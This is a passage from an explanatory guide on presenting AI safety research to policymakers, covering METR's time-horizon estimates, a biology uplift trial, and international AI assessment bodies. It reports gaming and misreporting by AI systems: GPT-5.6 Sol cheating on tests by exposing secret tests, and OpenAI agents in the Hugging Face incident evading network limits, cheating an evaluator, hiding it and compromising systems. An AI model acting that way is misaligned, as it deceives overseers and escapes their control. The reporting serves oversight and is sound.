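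3. How sure she is. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a gap, but she tested one version of the chatbot in one week.
4. Which decision it bears on. In September the agency settles whether its guidance will ask companies to test in every language they sell in. Her result has little bearing on whether chatbots should give medical advice at all.
5. What the options are. The agency can leave the guidance alone, ask for tests in the main languages, or ask companies to switch off medical answers in languages they have not tested.
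6. What would change the conclusion. If the company retests its current version and the gap has nearly closed, the case for new guidance is much weaker.

Research training covers the measurement and its error, but the later steps also need facts about the agency.

### How officials read results

Experiments with officials show that readers are likely to go wrong on uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by m percentage points, and then reads a study that estimates the rise at y. Under the standard rule for learning from evidence, her new estimate should be m + k(y − m). The weight k equals v/(v + s), where v is the variance of her own estimate and s is the variance of the study's. If she expects 3 points, with a variance of 1, and the study finds 5, she should move to 4 if the study's variance is also 1, but only to 3.4 if its variance is 4. An official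 who neglects variance would reach about the same estimate in both cases.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers responded to new evidence. They recruited most of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops or headquarters. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of cash transfers and school meals. They then saw invented results, some better and some worse than they had expected, with wide confidence intervals, narrow ones or none, and gave their probabilities again. They changed their estimates more after better-than-expected results than after worse ones. They also seemed to take too little account of the width of the intervals, though this result was noisier and reached significance in only one of three analyses. In a simulation of these two biases over six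 studies, the typical participant ended up estimating an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1, with a 95 percent range 2.2 points wide when it should have been 3.2.

Researchers' biases were not significantly smaller than policymakers', so the problem is not specific to officials. Participants did respond to uncertainty when they divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who had seen wide confidence intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Participants also used information about precision better when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals.

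Decision makers do not always give much weight to sample size, however. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of invented programme evaluations. Each evaluation was a table of 15 features that varied at random, and participants could recommend either programme or neither. A large effect made a recommendation 28 percentage points more likely than no effect did. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points, and using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also rated the same method as more trustworthy when the effect was large. Only 0.7 percent of the people invited took part, and their choices were hypothetical. In the trials that DellaVigna and colleagues followed, where cities had to act, whether a mailing already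 existed mattered far more than it did in this survey, and the size of the effect mattered less.

Programmes with large effects gained more than 10 points when Spohn and colleagues gave the effect as a percentage change instead of in percentage points. If a model's harmful answers go from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a writer can truthfully report a rise of 100 percent or of 0.1 percentage points. A writer who reports only the version that will win support comes close to the stealth advocacy that Pielke criticised. Giving both frequencies avoids the problem.

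Readers also have trouble judging how much an effect is worth. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested this with senior American federal employees. The sample was 192 people in 22 agencies, according to a government summary, the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Each participant saw six invented programmes that differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they changed the outcome of interest or an intermediate one. For each programme, participants named the highest cost at which they would fund it. Doubling a programme's impact raised this stated value by only about 26 percent, an elasticity of 0.33, where 1 would mean that value rose in proportion to impact.

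Two simple aids helped. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, and giving participants the annual cost per person reached raised it by 0.20, though they could have calculated it themselves. An elasticity below 1 is not necessarily a mistake, since an official may value launching a programme whatever its size, but that preference should not change because someone has calculated the cost per person. When asked what kept them from using evidence, federal employees most often chose "uncertainty about how to turn evidence into action" and difficulty in interpreting what recommendations implied.

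All these experiments used social programmes with measurable benefits, whereas AI risk often involves rare, severe harm. None of them tested whether officials would respond more to a reassuring safety result than to an alarming one, as the optimism in Vivalt and Coville's data might suggest. The safest lessons to carry over are that a writer should do the arithmetic for the reader, put the sample size in words next to the result, and set the options side by side.

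### A time horizon with three values

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that estimated the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The curve can be written p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

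The estimate is steady only when the suite has plenty of tasks longer than h. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at most of those, h lies beyond the data. If a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 65 percent of eight-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of about 43 hours. If it completes 72 percent of the eight-hour tasks instead, the horizon is about 680 hours.

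GPT-5.6 Sol added another difficulty because it often cheated. METR counts as cheating any attempt to exploit bugs in the test or use a method the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
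|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several informative long tasks, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

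*Misleading wording.* A hurried reader of Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* could conclude that "GPT-5.6 Sol can work alone for nearly seven weeks." The article correctly converted 270 hours into nearly seven human working weeks and explained where the figure came from, but the reader's version counts cheating as success and leaves out the words "half the time". It also confuses human working time with how long the model runs, a mistake that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against. The low figure can also mislead. "GPT-5.6 Sol manages 11 hours, so it is no more capable than older models" ignores that the interval around that estimate reaches 40 hours.

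One accurate wording is "METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol completes software tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time if cheating counts as failure. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR excludes the cheating, and to over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust." An official can't do much with this because it doesn't connect the measurement to any choice.

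*Wording fit for a decision.* Suppose the head of a government department's digital service must decide whether the model may change the department's software without review. The length of task it can finish matters less to her than how it behaves when it gets stuck:

> METR could not establish how long a task this model can finish. It found that the model cheated on tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. Our software also has tests, and the model might try to pass them without fixing the fault. We can keep the model off our systems, let it propose changes that a programmer checks, or let it work unreviewed on internal tools only. Checking takes staff time but keeps most of the benefit. A three-month pilot, with tests the model cannot see, would show whether we can relax the checks.

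A regulator who wants to know whether the model could automate AI research needs a different paragraph. It should say that METR does not believe the model could fully automate that work, and that METR bases this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It should also say that METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information, and METR warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

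The last step, saying what would change the conclusion, is easy to get wrong here. Less cheating in the next model's results should reassure a regulator only if the regulator also has deep access to the company's internal systems. This model cheated fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported such behaviour. If a later model showed much less cheating, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

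### Novices in a biology laboratory

The second example concerns uplift, how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

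The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, so their trial was far too small to reliably detect a difference at the rates that occurred. They calculate that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

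After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that uses the results of each task to help estimate the others. The model estimated that people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it on a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. These analyses use more of the data, but a calculation chosen after the main result is known deserves less trust than one registered beforehand.

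This trial invites two opposite mistakes:

"AI does not help amateurs make viruses" is misleading because failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none. "AI makes amateurs 40 percent more likely to make a virus" is also misleading because it applies an uncertain figure for a typical task to the whole job, which nobody in the trial attempted from end to end.

An accurate summary would read, "In a 2025 trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core laboratory steps. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles the success rate. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that novices with AI were about 1.4 times as successful, with a plausible range from somewhat less successful to more than 2.5 times as successful."

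*Wording fit for a decision.* Suppose a security ministry must decide whether to require AI companies to keep filters that block detailed help with making viruses:

> AI models from mid-2025 probably gave novices in a stocked laboratory modest help. If about 7 in 100 novices succeed with the internet alone, our best estimate is that 9 would with AI, though the data fit anything from 5 to 15. Real attempts would be harder because the trial supplied the equipment and materials, but newer models or more skilled users could make them easier. The trial does not estimate the worst case, and its researchers advise against using it that way. It gives little reason either to drop the filters or to make them permanent. A larger trial with current models would change our advice.

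The figures of 9, 5 and 15 come from multiplying the internet group's rate by 1.32, 0.69 and 2.35. This ignores the uncertainty in that rate, which rests on only five people, but it gives the official something she can picture. If the ministry may have to pay for "a larger trial", the phrase also needs a number. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in the original trial.

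### What gets lost in summaries

A technical result has to be worded so that it stays accurate when people or machines shorten it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* claimed in its headline that the model cheats more than any before it. METR's claim covered only the cheating it detected, among public models it had tested with one particular agent program, and METR added that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. The article's opening restores some of these limits, but many people read only headlines.

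Language models can overgeneralise scientific findings when they summarise them. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: a finding about the people studied becomes a claim about people in general, a past-tense result is restated in the present tense, and a description becomes a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

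Companies have since replaced the models in that study, so the rates may no longer hold. The three changes are still a useful checklist for reviewing any summary, whoever wrote it. "AI does not help amateurs make viruses" makes the first two changes to a finding by Hong and colleagues, who wrote that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures.

Writers can make a qualification less likely to be lost by putting it in the same sentence as the number, since a limitation stated three paragraphs later is usually cut first. A phrase such as "in a trial of 153 novices using 2025 models" is harder to cut than a separate paragraph on limitations. It also helps if writers send their own two-sentence summary with the full text.

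### Checking that the decision-maker has understood

A decision-maker may not understand even a well-worded result. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) has become a less reliable sign that people understand the system. Engineers who wrote one by hand had to understand the system first. Now companies work faster, and AI can generate a coherent document that no person has thought through.

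One proposal is that the person who decides should state what they understand in a form that others can test. The statement would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and the consequences if it is wrong, and why this is the right decision to be taking. For each, the decision-maker should be able to trace, explain and challenge the reasoning, predict what would follow if something changed, and say how the reasoning would need revising. Nobody can do that for every technical detail, so the decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding but must give reasons for trusting it.

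The researchers tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent, built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, to write software for the robots. The team played both the experts and the decision-maker over 12 weeks. They began with a published argument from Google DeepMind that the model could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue its own aims, well enough to cause severe harm. The argument fit RobotCorp poorly because it covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and the team took "severe harm" there to mean more than a billion dollars. RobotCorp's limit was 10 million dollars, and its risks included injured workers.

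So the team first narrowed the question from general use across the company to use by the product development team. Then they replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a decision to keep investing in controls and evidence that might support deployment later. A chief executive who had simply read Google DeepMind's argument and found it convincing would have had no reason to make either change.

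They also designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding. In one, he explains the system to a colleague without notes, and passes if the colleague can then restate the hazards and controls correctly. In another, an expert describes a change, such as halving the staff who check the agent's code, and he predicts which parts of the argument weaken. An expert may also plant errors in a document for him to find. He keeps a register of what he does not understand, noting whether the decision depends on it. In the RobotCorp register, the internal design of Gemini 2.5 needs no action because only the model's results matter. The decision does depend on the claimed performance of the oversight controls, but the decision-maker understood only their purpose. He must resolve that gap, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

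On the morning of the Challenger launch, managers told the director of the Marshall Space Flight Center that a concern had been raised and resolved. A register of this kind would have required the director to write down why he trusted that, and so to ask who had resolved the concern and how.

There is still little evidence for the method. RobotCorp is fictional, the people who built the argument also judged how well they understood it, and nobody has yet run the tests on a real decision-maker. Barrett and colleagues report that writing the statements forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding of material they had worked on for weeks, which is some evidence that people can read or even write a document and mistakenly feel they understand it. The full procedure would take more time than most ministers have, but a researcher can use its quickest parts in a half-hour meeting by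 asking the official to describe the finding in her own words and then asking what she would do if one number changed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the researcher might ask whether a time horizon of 30 hours instead of 11 would change her decision. If it would not, the time horizon can probably be left out of the briefing.

### The decision memo

Most AI policy work today serves as a literature review of technical risks, according to the forum post *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy*. The post is about a competition that the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting launched to bring safety research closer to government decisions. A literature review summarizes what researchers know about a topic and usually ends with what they should study next. A decision memo starts from a choice that a named person has to make by a certain date, and uses only the studies that bear on it.

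Published research often lacks other information that a memo needs. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to help analyse nearly 16,000 research documents and evaluations, and found that authors rarely report a programme's political context, its cost or whether anyone has replicated the result, though officials value this information. The memo's writer therefore has to add these facts, along with what she has learned about how the organisation makes decisions. She also has to include doing nothing among the options.

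The options belong side by side, as Toma and Bell's results suggest. For the ministry considering filters on virus-related help, the table might look like this:

| Option | If AI gives little help | If help is near the top of the range | Who acts, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Nothing is lost | About 15 in 100 novices could succeed instead of 7, and companies may drop their filters | Nobody; no direct cost |
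| Requirement for one year, with a new trial | Some biologists lose useful answers for a year | Filters stay on while better evidence comes in | Companies run the filters; the ministry pays for the trial |
| Permanent requirement | Biologists keep losing useful answers until the law changes | Filters stay on | Companies run the filters; a regulator enforces the rule indefinitely |

The table shows that the decision depends little on whether the best estimate is 1.3 or 1.4. It depends more on how the ministry weighs a year of inconvenience for biologists against a small chance of a very bad outcome, which the trial cannot settle.

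Whether the memo should recommend one of the options in the table depends on which of Pielke's roles the writer has taken. An honest broker would present the options without recommending one, and describe each in a form its supporters would accept. But officials often ask for a recommendation, and a researcher who gives one should keep it separate from the findings, so that a minister who rejects the advice can still use the evidence. The memo should also include a date or event that reopens the question, such as the release of a new model or the result of the new trial, and the name of the person who will watch for it.

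## Assessing a body of evidence and deciding how much is enough

A memo about virus-related filters can rest on one trial, because the trial measured something close to what the ministry needs to know. A minister who asks whether AI agents could escape human control, or whether young people are losing jobs because of AI, faces hundreds of studies that measured different things and do not agree. In an assessment, experts weigh these studies together and state what they show overall. Even with a good assessment, the minister still has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to act on.

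Two international assessments of AI serve governments in this way. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The United Nations General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

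### How many studies become one assessment

Governments first give assessors a mandate, which sets the questions they will address and what they will leave out. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, covered general-purpose AI broadly, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped those four topics to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and left the broader concerns to others such as the UN panel. That panel covers opportunities as well as risks, but only outside the military domain, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Its reports are therefore unlikely to assess autonomous weapons, and that omission is not evidence that the weapons are safe. Neither body recommends policies.

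The next step is to choose the authors. Bengio leads the safety report's writing team of more than 30 people, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise him. For its panel, the UN held an open call in the autumn of 2025 that drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. He proposed 40 names, no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them. A chair with a team he knows can start writing sooner, while an open call gives more countries a reason to accept the result. Bengio and at least four other members of the UN panel have worked on the safety report as writers, advisers or government nominees, so agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than agreement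 between two unrelated groups would be.

Drafting involves more judgement than readers usually notice. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had to reconcile two findings on employment. Among American workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the results may differ simply because the American figure covers only young workers and the Danish one, as the panel reports it, does not.

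Drafters also have to notice when several studies share a source. Ten papers that cite the same measurement provide no more evidence than that one measurement. The UN panel warns that companies largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data that companies choose to share. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities still rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, and they ask how the panel corrects for this.

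Outside specialists then comment on early drafts of the safety report. Government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups later comment on a full draft, and the writers adopt the suggestions they consider appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reviewed the 2026 edition, which assesses the kind of product they sell. Company reviewers can correct errors that outsiders would miss, but they can also press for softer wording. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, deals with this by publishing reviewers' comments with the writers' answers.

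Governments have different roles in the bodies that assess evidence. At the IPCC, they approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them power over the wording but makes it hard for them to dispute the text later. Government nominees to the International AI Safety Report gave "technical feedback only", and the UN has no right to review or approve its panel's findings. This leaves both bodies freer from government control, but no government has committed itself to their findings. An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the safety report's advisory panel in 2025, but the 2026 edition's list of countries does not include the United States.

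Most decision-makers read only a report's summary or hear someone else's interpretation of it. At the launch of the UN panel's preliminary report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (Global Issues, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). The panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. Guterres is free to urge action, but a minister who hears him present the report could easily conclude that the scientists had recommended acting quickly.

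An assessment of AI also starts to go out of date before it is published. Writing on the first safety report ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than any earlier model on several hard tests. Bengio added a chair's note telling readers to bear this in mind when they read the risk assessments, and said he had until recently thought one of those tests out of reach. In October and November 2025 his team published two short Key Updates, one on capabilities and the other on safeguards. The UN panel publishes once a year and can issue thematic briefs in between. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that each working group report every six months.

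### Independence, speed and disagreement

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Final say over the text | Bengio and the writing team | The 40 members |
| Who provides the staff | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded | The UN's digital office, with two other UN agencies |
| Time to a first report | Six months from the summit to an interim report, fourteen to the full one | Four months from the first meeting to a preliminary report |
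| Fast publications | Chair's note, Key Updates | Thematic briefs |
| Disagreement | The 2025 experts state that they disagree on questions "minor and major" | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |

Both bodies promise their authors full control of the text, and both depend on governments or the UN for staff. It is harder for the UN panel to stay independent of states, because states appointed its members and it reports to their annual meeting on AI governance. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* reports that when the Assembly made the appointments, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Members keep their seats until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes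 Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, so a government that dislikes a finding cannot quickly replace them.

The panel's rules are less settled than its membership. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution. Its author, Tony Oweke, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The resolution does not specify how the panel should make its own rules. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a meeting of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

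The UN panel worked quickly, probably because its members could draw on the safety report and similar reviews. Its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but, as Tucker and colleagues complain, it mostly smooths the disagreements over. An official who reads that a whole document has "broad consensus" cannot tell which sentences the members disputed. IPCC writers instead attach confidence to individual claims, using a fixed scale on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent.

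The safety report handles disagreement differently, by presenting the range of views. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030. A range this wide gives a minister little to plan with, though the 2026 edition adds scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that surveys experts and skilled forecasters.

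### A fast assessment of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during internal testing its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September as an advance unedited version, drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's independent investigation and wider research. Its account of the events therefore depends partly on what the companies chose to disclose.

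*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats several findings as established. Between May and July, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. Several safeguards failed at once, including network isolation, monitoring, and the handling of passwords and keys.

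The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It extrapolates to more capable agents, examining how the same mechanisms could produce more serious cases. These agents could be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, and a failure in one company could spread across borders.

The panel considered the likelihood and timing of severe loss of control unknown and did not estimate either. It did not find this uncertainty reassuring, because OpenAI's success in stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop stronger ones. No single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The brief offers options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity rather than recommendations.

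This separation is the most useful feature of the brief, but publicity blurred it almost immediately. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which one incident at one company cannot establish. Common Dreams then repeated the word "unravelling" in its headline, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

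The press release also gives two explanations of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one is that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Someone who accepts only the default explanation would fix the network and the passwords, while someone who accepts the more serious one would also want changes to training, which would be much more expensive. The incident is consistent with both, because weak security gave the agents the opportunity but does not explain why they took it. METR concluded in its August investigation that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. That fits agents that had learned to pursue high scores, which is a narrower claim than that they had adopted goals of their own in general.

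### Who pays the assessors, and who checks them

Criticism of the panel's finances began a week after its preliminary report. The report lists the panel's donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden objected that it omits the amounts given, any conditions attached to the money, and declarations of individual members' interests. They added that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

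The accusation became more specific in September. Four days after the brief was published, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for Byline Times, that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. He also reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. In June, the UN had responded to the general question about the panel's independence by saying that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, and that the UN staff who support the panel do not direct its scientific work.

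The Umeå researchers want each member's interests published, which goes further than acknowledging a conflict. Disclosure to the UN lets officials manage a conflict but does not let outsiders judge whether they did. The conflict does not show that the findings are wrong. The brief criticized OpenAI harshly, which would be surprising from a panel protecting OpenAI's investors, though a rival's investors might welcome the criticism. Readers can check the brief's facts against METR's investigation, but the credibility of its more interpretive claims, such as how far to blame training methods, depends more on who made them.

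Interests can also be non-financial. Bengio helps to lead LawZero, a non-profit that works on a safer alternative to today's AI agents, and in the press release he questioned how companies train those agents. His position is public, so readers can take it into account. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, 23 years after its founding, following an outside review prompted by errors in one of its reports.

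Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues in *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy* (2025) that researchers have ways to produce evidence and have begun to synthesise it, but have no mechanism for forming a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, to fill this gap with pilot projects that borrow from the IPCC. He anticipates and rejects the objections that AI researchers disagree too much and that a conference should stay out of policy.

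His claim of a complete gap is harder to defend now that the UN panel exists, but the panel's treatment of disagreement leaves room for his idea. A conference could also choose experts without states appointing them, though it would find it harder to avoid the influence of companies, which employ many of its authors and sponsor its meetings. Machine-learning researchers also have no special knowledge of labour markets or law. The most practical pilot might be a poll. The University of Chicago's Clark Center asks a fixed group of economists whether they agree with a statement about policy and how confident they are, and publishes each answer under the economist's name. A similar poll on AI risk would show where researchers disagree, and anyone could look up the respondents' employers.

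### The evidence dilemma in numbers

No assessment can remove the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early could entrench measures that do not work. A simple calculation shows what this choice depends on.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and fully prevents a harm of 100. Nobody knows whether the risk is real, but a year of waiting will settle the question. If the risk is real, the harm has a 50 percent chance of occurring during that year. Let p be the probability that the risk is real. Acting now costs 1 either way. Waiting costs nothing if the risk is not real and an average of 50 if it is, so its expected cost is 50p. Acting now is therefore better when p is above 2 percent.

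In general, the threshold is p* = C/(e × q × H), where C is the cost of the precaution, e is the share of the harm it prevents, q is the chance that the harm occurs during the wait if the risk is real, and H is the size of the harm. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Changed assumption | Act now if the risk is more likely to be real than |
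|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The precaution costs 10 | 20% |
| The harm is 10,000 | 0.02% |
| The chance of harm during the year is 5% | 20% |
| The precaution prevents only half the harm | 4% |
| The precaution cannot be withdrawn, and costs 9 more if it proves unnecessary | about 17% |
| Waiting settles nothing, and the harm can still strike in any later year | 1% |

In the last two rows, an irrevocable precaution is harder to justify because the government keeps paying for it even after learning that it was pointless. Uninformative waiting makes acting now easier to justify, because a government that never acts on a real risk will almost certainly suffer the harm eventually. The choice is then between paying 1 now and an expected loss of 100p over time. The formula also ignores what a government pays if it waits, finds that the risk is real and then takes the precaution, but counting that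 payment only lowers the first figure from 2 percent to 1.98 percent.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has agreed on any of the values for AI. The calculation still shows which disagreements matter. Two advisers who put p at 10 and 40 percent would both act in the first case, so they don't need to agree on p. If the precaution costs 10 and cannot be withdrawn, they may reach different decisions. The UN panel's brief gives no value for p, so an official who wants one has to ask forecasters or the panel's members individually.

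Quite weak evidence can change the right decision when the threshold for acting is low. For example, experts might think a risk is 1 percent likely to be real, then see a study result that is five times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to nearly 5 percent, which is above the 2 percent threshold. Starting from the same 1 percent, a government that insisted on being 95 percent sure would need evidence about 1,900 times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not.

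A low threshold also means most precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. If a government faced 100 separate risks, each 3 percent likely to be real, acting on all of them would cost 100 and prevent an expected 150 of harm in the first year. But on average, 97 of the precautions would be against dangers that did not exist. Voters and companies would notice those 97, and might stop trusting the officials who warned them.

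### How high a standard

Bommasani wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), an article in *Science*, with a large group of colleagues, several of whom also helped write an expert report for California's governor. It argues that policy should follow scientific understanding rather than hype, and that highly committal policy should meet a high standard of evidence. A rule that forbids a whole class of models would presumably be committal in this sense, while a duty to publish test results would be much less so. The article also calls on governments to use policy to speed up the production of evidence rather than wait for it.

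Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The paper appeared some months before the *Science* article and responded to earlier calls of the same kind, but its argument applies to the article too. They accept that evidence is irreplaceable but object that setting too high a standard for it leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. Researchers find it easier to document harms that are measurable and have happened before, such as biased hiring, than harms without precedent, such as loss of control. Companies also decide which of their own findings to publish, so the absence of evidence may reflect their choices.

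They add that demands for more evidence have served as a delaying tactic, and cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. The tobacco case is well documented, and one company wrote in a 1969 internal memo that "doubt is our product". But these examples could be called selective, because we now know that smoking and carbon emissions do serious harm. A fair count would include scares that faded. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after it caused cancer in rats. It dropped them in 2000 after scientists found that the mechanism did not apply to people. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more evidence, but it can't show whether a particular demand is wrong.

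The two sides mostly focus on different factors in the calculation. Bommasani and colleagues have in mind measures that cost a lot or are hard to undo, for which the threshold is high. Casper and colleagues have in mind large harms and the possibility that waiting will settle nothing if companies control the evidence, both of which lower the threshold. Neither side offers figures for an actual measure. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, and could help write the same summary of the evidence while disagreeing about how much of it a government needs.

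The two groups of researchers agree most closely on what governments should do first. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to seek evidence, and list 15 goals, including registering models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues favour testing before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

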